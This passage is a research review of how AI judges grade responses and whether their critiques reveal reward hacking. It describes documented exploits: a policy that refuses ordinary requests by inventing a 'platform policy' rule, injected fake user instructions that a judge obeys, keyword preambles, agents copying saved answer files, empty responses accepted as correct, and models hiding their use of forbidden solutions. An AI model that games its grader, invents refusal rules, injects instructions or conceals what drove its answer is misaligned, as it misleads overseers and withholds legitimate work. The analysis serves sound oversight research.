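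All six models correctly handled every case with a clear winner or a complete tie. But when the criteria conflicted, each model still named a winner in some of the 1,345 cases, from 9% for Mistral-Small-24B to 81% for GLM-4-9B. Many of these choices depended on the order in which the responses were presented. GLM-4-9B named a winner in 1,091 conflicts but picked the same response after the order was swapped in only 176. Across the six models, 577 choices stayed the same when the order was swapped, and all of them went to the response that had won more criteria, even though the instructions banned choosing a winner that way.

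Reasoning almost eliminated these errors when the rule was explicit and the grades were supplied. In a further test of three models with reasoning enabled, Pan and colleagues found two violations in 9,720 judgments. But reasoning can't make up for a trade-off missing from the rubric. When GPT-6.1 Sol had to judge the responses directly and the rubric didn't specify a trade-off, it did not state its premise in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. In those cases, an auditor would see a confident verdict and no sign that another reading of the same rubric would have reversed it.

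### Critiques that don't fit their scores

Sometimes a single judgment shows a mismatch between a judge's written criticisms and its score. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models mark 224 real high-school mathematics answers. In one answer, the student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini 3 Pro called this a "Major Error" but awarded 11 of 14 points, while the expert awarded 2. In another answer, it pointed out an incomplete proof and a mistake in summing a series, but awarded 10 points, while the expert awarded 5.

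Mao and colleagues conclude that in these two cases the judge had less trouble finding the errors than deciding how many points to deduct for them. They chose both cases for their large gaps, so the cases don't show how often this happens. Overall, Gemini 3 Pro's scores were at least two points away from the expert's on 28.7% of the answers. When a second person marked 50 of the answers, none of the scores differed by that much. The most common problem among Gemini's 64 large misses was misjudging how severely to penalise an error, which accounted for 26.

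Gemini's critique of the trigonometry answer discloses that the score was high because Gemini gave credit for later steps that followed logically from the mistake. A monitor that only checked whether the judge had caught the error would find nothing wrong, but one that compared the critique with the score could spot the leniency.

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked this kind of consistency on a larger scale. Two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, assessed medical and scientific answers against rubrics. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then read each critique and decided whether it supported the verdict. The researchers repeated the audit in eight settings, one for each combination of the two judges, two policies and two subjects.

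Critiques matched true-or-false verdicts better than ratings from 0 to 10 in seven of the eight settings, probably because a critique can easily show that an answer meets a criterion without showing why it deserves a seven instead of an eight. When the judge had to assess every criterion in one reply, consistency fell sharply for the smaller judge, and results were mixed for the larger one.

Critiques were also more consistent with the verdict in seven of eight settings when the judge wrote the verdict first. Those critiques can't have produced the verdicts, but the judge could have written them to fit. The audit can therefore catch critiques that contradict their scores, but a critique that passes may still be a post-hoc rationalization. The auditor is also a language model, and its errors could affect the rates.

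### Calculating the total with a fixed formula

One remedy for hidden weightings is to take the overall score out of the judge's hands. The judge decides only whether a response meets each criterion, and ordinary software computes the total. Zhang and colleagues describe a common version for use in training:

reward = (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_K z_K) / (sum of the positive weights).

Here, z is 1 if the response meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is that criterion's weight. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for the right diagnosis and 3 for telling the patient when to seek help, and subtracts 4 for recommending unnecessary antibiotics. A response that gives the right diagnosis but recommends unnecessary antibiotics and doesn't say when to seek help would earn (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125.

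Because the formula makes the weighting explicit, an auditor can trace a high reward to the criteria that produced it. The judge also can't settle a conflict between criteria by adding its own premise. In the trigonometry example, the judge couldn't name a major error and then choose a generous total, but it could still grade the individual steps too generously.

Using a formula doesn't have to make the verdicts less accurate. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute grades and learned new weights from reference labels. Average agreement with reference labels on new data rose from 66.5% to 72%, and all 21 judges improved. With only 256 labels from each data source, learning new weights worked better than fine-tuning for all four judges tested. Fine-tuning on the full training data did better for three of them.

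However, learned weights can include biases from the labels. In the reference data, more verbose responses tended to win in one collection, Nectar, and lose in another, PPE Best-of-K, so a formula fitted to Nectar might reward verbosity. An auditor could at least see that weight and remove it, if verbosity was a listed attribute and wasn't mixed up with another attribute, such as detail.

Even when a fixed formula computes the total, factors the judge doesn't mention can still influence the criterion grades. In the sourdough example, the line about the specialist could still lead the judge to decide that the answer "gives safe advice", and the formula would carry that mistake into the total. The critique for that criterion would cover safety but not mention the line, so detecting the line's influence would take a counterfactual edit.

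Pan and colleagues found that how well criterion scores account for a person's overall preference depends on who gave the scores. They applied a fixed rule to comparisons made by people. The rule picks a winner only if one response is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. It contradicted a person's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when it used that person's own criterion scores, and in 28.8% when it used the average scores of other people. Models had a similar problem when they had to grade the criteria themselves. GPT-6.1 Sol was instructed not to name a winner when criteria conflict, but it named one in 16 of 45 presentations of response pairs where four people agreed that the criteria conflicted.

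A judge's grades also depend on how it is asked for them. When Feuer and colleagues had judges assess each criterion separately instead of all at once, the scores changed greatly, although the ranking of models stayed largely the same. A stable ranking may be good enough for a benchmark, but in training, a fixed formula would turn the changed grades into different rewards.

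## If a judge is right for the wrong stated reason, what does that predict?

A judge can pick the better answer and explain its choice badly. Two papers from February 2026 link the quality of judges' stated reasons to how well those judges train other models, even though the training reward usually depends only on the verdict. Their results are the best evidence so far that critiques contain information an auditor can use, although neither paper tests whether the reasons are faithful.

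### Two judges with the same accuracy

Lai and colleagues measure spurious correctness (a right verdict with a wrong stated reason, such as praising a kind reply for its bullet points) as

S-Corr = (correct verdicts whose rationale fails a check) / (all correct verdicts).

Gemini 3 Pro compares the judge's rationale with a reference rationale for the same pair of answers. It identifies the decisive factors in the reference, looks for them in the judge's rationale, and fails the rationale if the two don't match. For example, if the reference cites a maths error and the judge cites poor tone, the judge's rationale fails. A vague remark, such as that one answer is more detailed, also fails.

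The paper compares RRM-32B, a model built for judging, with Qwen3-14B, a smaller general-purpose model. The table gives percentages on three sets of answer pairs.

| Dataset | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | S-Corr, RRM-32B | S-Corr, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7 | 74.1 | 59.0 | 40.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5 | 87.9 | 36.7 | 20.1 |
| PPE-Preference | 65.1 | 65.2 | 62.4 | 36.9 |

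RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B are almost equally accurate, but RRM-32B gives acceptable reasons less often. Out of 100 HelpSteer3 pairs, RRM-32B gets about 75 right and gives an acceptable reason for 31 of them, while Qwen3-14B gets about 74 right and gives an acceptable reason for 44.

Lai and colleagues then used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B. For every prompt, the judge compared the copy's answer with a fixed answer from another model. The copy received a reward of +1 if the judge preferred its answer and −1 otherwise. It also received −1 if its answer was much longer than the fixed one, which limited what it could gain by padding.

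The reward rose steadily with both judges. On separate tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the scores of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed. A rising reward with falling quality suggests reward hacking. Signs of this risk appeared in the judges' rationales but not in their accuracy, and a developer could check the rationales before training starts.

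### Does the pattern hold for more judges?

Seven judges went through this kind of training experiment: RRM-32B, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B, and four that Lai and colleagues trained themselves. The researchers correlated each policy's average test score with its judge's accuracy, and also with the judge's fidelity score. The fidelity score is the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the rationale are right:

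fidelity score = accuracy × (1 − S-Corr).

The last two columns of this table recalculate the correlations from the published scores without RRM-32B.

| Dataset | Accuracy, seven judges | Fidelity, seven judges | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

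RRM-32B strongly affects this comparison because its accuracy is ordinary, but its rationales and the policy trained with it are the worst. Without RRM-32B, accuracy also predicts training results fairly well. The fidelity score still predicts them better on all three datasets, but six judges built from two base models are too few to show how much better.

The paper shows the collapse only in a graph. Its correlations imply that the policy trained with RRM-32B averaged about 55, slightly above its starting score of 53.9. The policy may have fallen from a higher score earlier in training, or the correlations may use a version from before the worst of the decline.

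### Matching reasons one at a time

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared judges' reasons with human ones in more detail. They took 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs for which people had explained their preferences, and had GPT-5 break the explanations into three to seven separate, specific reasons per pair, each supported by the answers themselves. Each judge then listed its five main reasons, and another model scored from 0 to 1 how fully each one matched each human reason.

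One broad reason could match several human ones, so the researchers allow each reason only one partner. They choose the pairing with the highest total score and calculate

rationale consistency = (1/N) × Σ (S_k / H_k), summed over k = 1 to N.

Here N is the number of answer pairs, S_k is the highest total for pair k, and H_k is the number of human reasons for that pair. A judge that fully matches two of four human reasons and half matches a third scores 2.5/4, or about 0.63, on that pair.

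In one example, a user wanted adverts for "Tips" about playing your game in advance to relieve stress, with a limit of 100 characters. Answer A left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit. Answer B kept to the limit but didn't mention playing in advance. The human explanation included all four points and favoured B.

OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose B. o3 identified A's length, the missing name and B's omission, so it scored 3 out of 4. o3-mini credited B for its emoji, its clearly labelled options and its heading, which described the adverts as "Under 100 Characters". It criticised A for not mentioning the limit but never checked whether A met it, and it scored 0.

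This difference also appeared across the whole benchmark. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models tested reached about 0.4 on rationale consistency, but it is hard to tell how good or bad that is without a score for people judging the same pairs. The human reasons were extracted under instructions to keep only problems and errors, so a judge could lose credit for correctly explaining what the better answer did well.

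Qwen Plus and DeepSeek-R1 produced almost the same scores when used for the matching (R² = 0.983). The judges' ranking was also similar on 207 creative-writing pairs annotated by a different group of people, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

Wang, Liu and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to mean that a judge gives the right answer for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually means that a model strategically behaves well during training while pursuing other goals. Nothing in the o3-mini example suggests that the model was trying to deceive anyone.

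### Who wrote the reference reasons?

In the benchmark built by Lai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference rationales, graded how well other rationales matched them, and ranked first as a judge. A model is likely to grade explanations favorably when they resemble its own. Gemini's spurious correctness was 5.6% on HelpSteer3, 1.7% on RewardBench 2 and 1.6% on PPE-Preference. Its accuracy on PPE-Preference was 62.7%, the fourth lowest of 20 judges, yet its rationales for correct verdicts almost never failed.

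For RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, Gemini was also given the label showing which answer should win when it wrote the references. It was instructed to justify that label and, if the answers didn't differ in substance, to explain how tone, brevity or formatting supported it. These references are therefore post-hoc rationalizations by design. When Gemini judged the PPE-Preference pairs without the labels, its choice differed from the label on 37% of them, so in many of its references it was probably justifying a choice it wouldn't have made.

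Favouritism is less of a concern on HelpSteer3, where Gemini combined comments from human evaluators. It also doesn't easily explain the gap between RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, since neither is a Gemini model. GPT-5 with thinking on had slightly lower spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 than Gemini 2.5 Pro (11.7% against 12.4%), so models from other developers can match the references too.

People checked Gemini's grading on 53 of Qwen3-14B's HelpSteer3 rationales, and its F1 score against their judgments was 0.90, where 1 is perfect. This is good agreement, but if the F1 score treats a pass as the positive result, a grader that passed everything would score about 0.75, because about 60% of Qwen3-14B's rationales pass on this dataset. The check also covered only the matching, so it doesn't show that the references gave the right reasons.

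Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared judges' critiques with human ones. On HelpSteer3, they found that 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, more than twice the 12.4% that Lai and colleagues report. The rate clearly depends on how researchers measure it, so comparisons between judges under one method are more trustworthy than any single percentage.

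Models also grade critiques more reliably when they have human critiques for comparison. Wang, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques as correct or incorrect and asked other models to do the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time when it assessed the critiques directly, and 92% with a method that compared their main points with those of a human critique. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 27% to 73%. An auditor who asks a second model whether a critique is sound, without a human reference, may therefore get many wrong answers.

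DeepSeek-V3.2's results raise another doubt about the measure. Lai and colleagues report that thinking before judging reduces spurious correctness, and it did for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-4B. But with thinking on, DeepSeek's rate rose on all three datasets, from 24.9% to 29.5% on HelpSteer3, while its verdicts became slightly more accurate. Perhaps it worked out its reasons in the thinking trace and then wrote a shorter rationale that failed because it was vague. If so, the measure partly reflects how much a judge writes down, and RRM-32B's high rate could have a similar cause.

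### Why might bad reasons predict bad training?

Lai and colleagues conclude that RRM-32B often bases its verdicts on unreliable shortcuts, which the policy then learns to exploit. Their conclusion assumes that a judge that cites bullet points as a reason actually favours them. But both papers test only whether rationales are correct, not whether they are faithful to what drove the verdict.

In the o3-mini example, the critique's rationale consistency is 0 whether or not B's "Under 100 Characters" heading swayed the judge, but the difference matters to an auditor. If the heading did sway o3-mini, its critique is faithful, and an auditor could predict that a policy would learn to claim it had met a limit without meeting it. If the heading made no difference and o3-mini mentioned it only to fill out its list, an auditor who relied on the critique would look for an exploit that doesn't exist.

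A high score is just as ambiguous, because a judge could match every human reason and still have decided on other grounds.

Bad rationales could also predict bad training because they reveal a weak judge. A judge choosing between two answers can often be right by luck. Suppose it knows the better answer for half the pairs and guesses at random on the rest. It will be right 75% of the time, and a third of its correct verdicts will be lucky guesses. Asking for reasons exposes many of those guesses, just as asking students to show their working does on a true-or-false exam. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that right answers with flawed reasoning were extremely rare on mathematics problems, where guessing seldom works.

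On this view, spurious correctness predicts training results because it measures a judge's ability better than accuracy does. A judge that often guesses gives a policy more to exploit, whatever reasons it writes. But guessing alone would explain a spurious correctness rate of only about 34% for RRM-32B on HelpSteer3, and the measured rate was 59%. Vague rationales, valid reasons missing from the reference, and real shortcuts could contribute to the difference.

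If the stated shortcuts do drive the judge's scores, an auditor can use the critiques to predict which exploit to expect, but if the critiques only reveal a weak judge, they just help the auditor decide which judge to avoid. Lai and colleagues don't report what the collapsed policy had learned to do, so we can't check whether it was producing the features that RRM-32B had praised.

### Rewarding judges for their reasons

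Both teams also tried to improve judges by rewarding their rationales. Lai and colleagues trained some judges in the standard way, on verdicts alone. Their own method, R-Align, rewards a correct verdict only if the rationale also matches the reference. During training, GPT-OSS-120B checked whether the rationales matched, because Gemini 3 Pro would have cost too much.

The table shows the judges' results on HelpSteer3 and the average test scores of the policies they trained.

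| Judge | Accuracy | S-Corr | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 72.9% | 45.8% | 58.1 |
| 8B, rewarded for verdicts | 72.9% | 44.6% | 57.6 |
| 8B, rewarded for verdicts and rationales | 73.1% | 34.6% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, no further training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| 14B, rewarded for verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| 14B, rewarded for verdicts and rationales | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

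Rewarding the 14B judge only for its verdicts made it more accurate but made its stated reasons worse. R-Align, which rewards both verdicts and reasons, improved both. The two trained 8B judges give the cleanest comparison because their accuracy differs by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of the three datasets. The policy trained with the R-Align judge still scored 2.1 points higher on average than the policy trained with the other judge. It did better on six of eight tests and worse on the two that measure instruction following and long conversations. The scores have no confidence intervals, so a single difference of this size could be partly due to chance, but the 14B judges show a similar gain.

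Wang, Liu and colleagues multiplied the reward for the verdict by a reward for the reasons, which was higher when the judge listed matching reasons near the top. Rationale consistency rose from 25% to 37%, while training on verdicts alone lowered it to 21%. The improvement carried over only weakly to creative writing, where it rose from 23.9% to 25.3%, while training on verdicts alone lowered rationale consistency to 16.8%.

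Training on verdicts alone also changed the kind of reasons judges gave. The share that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. With rewards for rationales, it fell to 0.05%. Wang, Liu and colleagues think one-sided praise suggests that a judge often picks the winner first and then looks for something to praise, which would be post-hoc rationalization. But they infer this from the wording, and a judge could also weigh both answers carefully and report only the winner's strengths.

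Policies trained with the improved judge scored higher on Arena Hard v2, a later version of the benchmark of difficult user requests, than policies whose judge had learned from verdicts alone. They scored 69.1% versus 62.0% on creative writing, and 21.2% versus 19.1% on other hard prompts, where the confidence intervals overlapped. The improved judge was also more accurate, scoring 82.0% versus 75.7% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, so its better verdicts could account for the better policies.

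Human critiques are expensive, which limits this kind of training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used 60,000 pairs, of which only 12,000 had human critiques. They trained a second model on those critiques to list the points a good critique should cover, then used its lists to grade critiques for the remaining pairs. If a critique covers m points correctly, misses u and gets e wrong, its score is 2m / (2m + u + 2e), so an error lowers the score more than an omission does. The resulting judges improved on earlier methods, including one that rewards rationale consistency, on seven benchmarks.

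### Did the drivers change, or only the text?

Training on rationales could make a judge use better evidence, or it could only teach the judge to write rationales the grader will approve. The improved policies are good evidence that the training changes more than the text. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, the policy's reward came from the judge's verdicts and the length limit. If R-Align had changed only the wording of critiques, the two 8B judges would have rewarded the same answers, and the policies trained with them should have differed only by chance.

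So at least some verdicts probably changed, along with what drove them, but the critiques may still not name the drivers that remain. A judge could learn to check for maths errors and still favour answers with bullet points. The training would teach it not to mention that bias, because a rationale about bullet points usually fails the match. But it wouldn't penalise the bias on pairs where the judge still picked the right answer. An auditor would then see better critiques but lose the clue to the bias that the old, incorrect ones might have provided.

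When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded judges only for their reasons, the judges learned to write good reasons and then give verdicts that contradicted them. The researchers therefore required a correct verdict as well. Li and colleagues also give credit for a critique only when the verdict is right, to keep good critiques tied to correct verdicts. But a judge could satisfy either rule without using its reasons to reach its verdict.

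*Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) studies models that answer questions and explain themselves, using scalar reward models that see only text as the graders, so its results don't directly measure judges' rationales. In one task, Llama-3.1-8B was told to solve maths problems without using the solutions included in its prompt. Including the solutions raised its accuracy by 18 percentage points, but the rate at which it acknowledged using them rose by less than two points.

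The reward models encouraged this kind of concealment by giving high scores to correct answers that didn't mention the forbidden solution and lower scores to those that acknowledged using it. When the researchers sampled 16 responses and kept the one with the highest reward, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while acknowledgments fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

In another task, the model was instructed to fill in a pronoun for someone with a stated occupation without relying on gender stereotypes. Ferreira and colleagues counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the stereotypical pronoun only when the occupation was shown, and the explanation didn't mention relying on the stereotype. Training with preferences from a large reward model raised the share of unfaithful explanations from 13.7% to 20.8%. With a smaller reward model, the share stayed about the same, at 13.2%. Grading explanations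 by their text can therefore make them less faithful, but doesn't always do so.

The researchers then gave the reward model information it couldn't get from the text. They removed the forbidden cue, ran the question again, and added a note to the original response if the answer had changed. With the large reward model, unfaithful explanations in the pronoun task fell to between 10.7% and 12.3%, depending on the rule for adding the note. On the maths problems, the notes helped less consistently.

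*JPO* (2026), a study outside AI judging, suggests that better training rationales can change what drives a model's decisions. It trained models to predict criminal judgments, using rationales from a teacher model that could see each court's decision. At first the teacher worked backwards from the decision, much as Gemini 3 Pro did for two of the datasets Lai and colleagues used. *JPO* then used a prompt that made the teacher reason forwards from the facts. Models trained on the forward rationales predicted sentences better. They were also much more consistent when legal collaborators changed one fact that should have changed the outcome, such as the quantity of drugs.

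Nobody appears to have published this kind of test for judges before and after training on rationales. A researcher could add bullet points to the worse answer in each pair and count how often the verdict changes. If R-Align removes a preference for bullet points, the verdict should change less often and the rationales should mention formatting less often. If only the mentions of formatting become rarer, the judge still has a preference that the policy can exploit, but an auditor can no longer see it in the rationales.

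## When a policy exploits a judge, do the critiques show it?

The exploit behind the RRM-32B collapse is unknown, but a few other studies describe what their policies did, and one quotes what the judges wrote about it.

When a policy exploits a judge, the judge's critiques might contain false claims that a reader can check. They might instead praise merits that sound real while something they don't mention raises the score, or they might give no useful reasons.

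### A refusal that scored nine out of nine

The best-documented case comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained small Qwen3 judges to imitate the scores of GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model they treated as the gold standard. Each judge scored responses from 0 to 9. Some judges learned from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning traces and wrote their own before scoring, while others gave only the score. The researchers trained policies with these judges for up to 1,200 steps, then had GPT-OSS-120B grade the policies' responses to separate prompts.

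Policies trained with non-reasoning judges earned rising scores from those judges but falling scores from GPT-OSS-120B, the usual sign of reward hacking. With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, both sets of scores rose. GPT-OSS-120B's scores climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which looked like success.

When the researchers read the outputs, they found that a policy built from Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse ordinary requests. When a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, it replied that "platform policy" didn't allow it to write text. It added a line marking the end of the response, followed by a note that the response had "correctly refused the task". Then it made up a rule that banned essays, word counts and advice about habits, and said several more times that the request broke this rule. The researchers found the same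 strategy in all 100 outputs they inspected.

GPT-OSS-120B gave this refusal a 9. In its reasoning trace, the judge treated the made-up rule as real, called the reply "a correct refusal", and credited it for giving a reason and offering alternatives. The judge's instructions included a warning to look for content designed to win a high score and to treat any such output as very poor. The judge considered this in the trace and concluded, "There's no adversarial content."

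A person who read the trace next to the user's request would probably have noticed the problem. Nothing in the judge's instructions banned essays, so the rule could only have come from the response. Someone who skimmed the trace without the request might have assumed the user had asked for something harmful. Even then, a count of how often the judge praised a refusal should have looked strange for a set of mostly harmless prompts.

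Replacing the human reader with a model might not have worked, because a second model that read the same response could make the same mistake as the judge. Liu and colleagues rewrote the judge's instructions several times, including with rules aimed at this trick, but the trick still worked on GPT-OSS-120B.

This example is limited evidence about critiques for two reasons. First, the printed trace comes from GPT-OSS-120B, which evaluated the policy, not from the Qwen3-4B judge that trained it. The smaller judge learned from GPT-OSS-120B's traces, so it may have reasoned similarly, but the paper doesn't print its reasoning. Second, the instructions told judges to output only a score, so a developer who discarded the traces would have had no explanation to read.

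### Instructions that the user never gave

The Llama policy also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from a baseline model. Its win rate was 89.6% in creative writing, slightly above DeepSeek-R1's, and 39.1% on hard prompts, which are mostly technical. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared two responses at a time, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. These scores put a small 2024 model within two points of OpenAI's o3 on both sets.

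The paper prints one of GPT-4.1's judgments of this second policy. The user's one-sentence request was for a Python script that takes a screenshot from a video every ten seconds. The policy wrote a script, then added a fake version of the request that also demanded two specific headings, the exact script it had just written, and the word "done" at the end. It repeated these demands several times between dozens of lines stating that the text was over.

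GPT-4.1 took the fake demands for the user's own and marked down the other response, from o3-mini, for not meeting them. Several of its statements are easy to check:

| What GPT-4.1 wrote | What a reader could find |
|---|---|
| The user required two headings, a particular script and a final "done" | The user's request contained none of this |
| The policy's response included no extra information | The response repeated its script and instructions over several pages |
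| The policy's answer was "exactly correct" | The script calls a screenshot function that the moviepy library doesn't provide, so it would probably crash |

The benchmark had a safeguard that might have prevented this. For hard prompts, GPT-4.1 must write its own answer before judging, which should give it an independent standard. But GPT-4.1 had already read the policy's response, and its "own answer" reproduced the policy's script and headings.

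Read on its own, this critique is harder to fault than the one about the refusal. It lists the requirements, checks each response against them and reaches the verdict that follows from those checks. An auditor searching a log of critiques for odd remarks might pass over it because it reads like careful work. The error becomes obvious only when the auditor compares the critique with the original request.

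The same is true of the empty templates in *Debate as Reward*, where the judge itself supplied the missing idea. The paper doesn't print any of these judgments, but its description implies that the judge discussed a sensible idea and correctly said it matched the real paper's abstract. The judge's error was believing that the policy had proposed the idea.

So critiques can reveal exploits of this kind if the reader also has the request and the response. But the researchers found both the refusals and the empty templates by reading the policy's outputs, which were strange enough to notice without a critique. GPT-OSS-120B's trace suggests that the trick worked because the judge treated the made-up rule as real, rather than because, say, the reply was short. Grading the refusal again without the rule would test this.

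### Praise that leaves out what raised the score

With other exploits, the judge's critique need not contain anything obviously false. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an automatic optimizer that rewrote the prompt of a contract-review agent. A judge checked whether the agent's reason for flagging a clause meant the same as a human reviewer's. The optimizer had the agent begin every reason with a fixed preamble full of terms the judge favored. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding defects.

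The paper doesn't print the judge's comments on these answers. A comment that the agent's reasons agreed with the human ones would have seemed plausible, since they now shared a vocabulary. A reader would need to know how the judge treated the same reasons without the preamble to see that the vocabulary had raised the score. Another example in the paper suggests how it might have treated them. An agent correctly flagged a clause but explained the problem from a different angle than the human reviewer, and the judge failed it because a standard phrase was missing.

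This optimizer changed a prompt instead of training a model, but it also kept whatever scored well. According to the same paper, none of the optimizer's earlier edits had pointed it towards the judge's tendency to reward keywords.

Critiques in the paper's code-review tests also sounded reasonable but missed serious faults. One judge gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional names. A human expert gave it 1, because the program kept claiming memory without releasing it and would eventually crash. Another program silently discarded every error, and the judge praised its error handling as defensive. No optimizer had produced these programs, so they aren't cases of reward hacking, but a policy trained with such a judge could learn to write tidy code that fails. A programmer could catch the mistakes by reading the code, but the critiques alone would give little reason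 to check it.

A critique can be true and still miss the exploit. In early runs on 47 contract cases, agents found saved copies of the expected answers and repeated them word for word. They passed every case, compared with 68.1% without access to the files. A critique saying that these answers matched the expected ones would have been correct. The cheating was discovered because one case had a faulty expected answer that no honest agent would give. One agent had also stated in its reasoning that it would output the exact string it had found, so its trace revealed more about the cheating than the judge's critique could have.

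The published exploits, such as a fake rule or an empty template, may be more blatant than most. Researchers found them by reading outputs, which is most likely to catch outputs that look absurd. They could miss a policy that had learned to sound slightly more authoritative or to use words that the judge scores highly.

### Verdicts without reasons

Some judges used in training write no critique. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies judges that are given a question, a reference answer and a response, and output only YES or NO for whether the response matches the reference. In one of the paper's training runs, the policy stopped solving problems and produced only short phrases that normally introduce a solution, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept outputting YES.

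The researchers noticed because, during training, responses suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the policy's KL divergence, a measure of how far it had moved from the model it started as, rose sharply. A trick that kept responses at a normal length might not have changed either statistic so visibly.

They then gave several judges ten empty responses, some of them just punctuation. Averaged over five sets of questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 66.8% of the time and GPT-4o 14.6%. Having the judge reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9%, but raised it for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. Written reasoning would give an auditor something to read, but it didn't reliably stop judges from accepting empty responses.

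Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped much more on mathematics. On grade-school problems, Qwen2.5-72B's rate fell from 87.6% to zero. The judge may have been solving the problem itself and comparing its solution with the reference, much as the judge in *Debate as Reward* supplied the missing idea. If so, a critique might contain a correct solution that the policy never gave, which a reader could catch. On more open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so this can't be the full explanation.

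The judges without reasoning in the study by Liu and colleagues are a similar case. The policies trained with them mostly reached the highest possible reward, while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell. The gap between the two graders shows that something went wrong, but the training judge produced no text to suggest what.

### Why training may favour exploits that critiques miss

Critiques are probably least helpful once a policy has learned to exploit the judge, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. When the judge recognises a trick as a fault, it usually lowers the score, and the policy learns to use that trick less. Tricks that the judge praises or overlooks get higher scores, so the policy uses them more. By the end of training, the remaining exploits are mostly ones that the judge doesn't describe as faults. This is an inference from how training works, not a measured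 result.

The training method that Liu and colleagues used, GRPO, makes the process easy to follow. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and each receives an advantage based on its reward r:

advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Here is an invented group of eight:

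| Responses | Judge's comment | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary answers | "Clear and mostly accurate" | 6 | 0.12 |
| One that asks the grader for full marks | "Tries to influence the grade" | 1 | −2.32 |
| One that falsely claims an expert checked it | "Well supported" | 9 | 1.59 |

The judge pointed out the request for full marks but missed the false claim of expert review. After many rounds, such requests will have almost disappeared and false claims of review will be common. The comments that would have alerted an auditor will disappear along with the requests.

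A test run before training can therefore make critiques look more useful than they will be later. Suppose a judge recognises 80 out of 100 tricks in a sample of early outputs. If the policy then drops the tricks that lower its reward, almost all the remaining cheating will come from the other 20. The critiques could then mention hardly any faults, even though the judge hasn't changed and the policy cheats more than it did at the start. An auditor relying on the early test might have expected them to expose about 80% of the cheating.

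Fixing the judge can continue the same process. In a preliminary experiment, Liu and colleagues saw policies produce text meant to win high scores, so they added the warning about such content and put markers around each response. The policy in the main experiment learned a strategy that worked despite both. This fits the argument, though two experiments aren't a controlled test of it.

*Debate as Reward* tried more than fifty judging prompts and found several exploits, including ideas that were very long, vague, or specific but irrelevant. Its final judge, in which two models debate and a third decides, approved no bad ideas in a set of 177 that experts had labelled, which included outputs from policies that had exploited earlier judges. However, the judge's reported recall (0.30) and accuracy (0.78) imply that it approved only about 17 ideas per run, too few to rule out a 10% error rate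 among its approvals. The set also can't include exploits that a policy would discover by training against the new judge.

### Where the argument is weaker

The argument assumes that a judge lowers the score when it names a fault, but judges don't always do this. Gemini 3 Pro called a mistake in a trigonometry answer a major error and still gave the answer 11 points out of 14. In the experiments with false expert notes, some judges stated the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. If judges criticize an exploit without lowering the score, it can survive training while the critiques keep describing it. An auditor could look for such exploits by searching for serious criticisms attached to high scores.

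Training also selects for responses that this particular judge rewards, and a human reader may still notice what is wrong with them. The refusals, for example, fooled a judge that reasoned at length and had instructions to look for manipulation, yet a person could see the problem in seconds. The critique's conclusion would mislead anyone who took it at face value, but the critique openly cited the made-up rule as a point in the response's favour.

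An auditor might therefore find the refusals by checking what the judge has started to praise more often, but would miss them by searching the critiques only for complaints. This works only for exploits that appear in the critiques in some form. If a confident tone raises the score but every critique is about accuracy, the praise may look the same throughout training.

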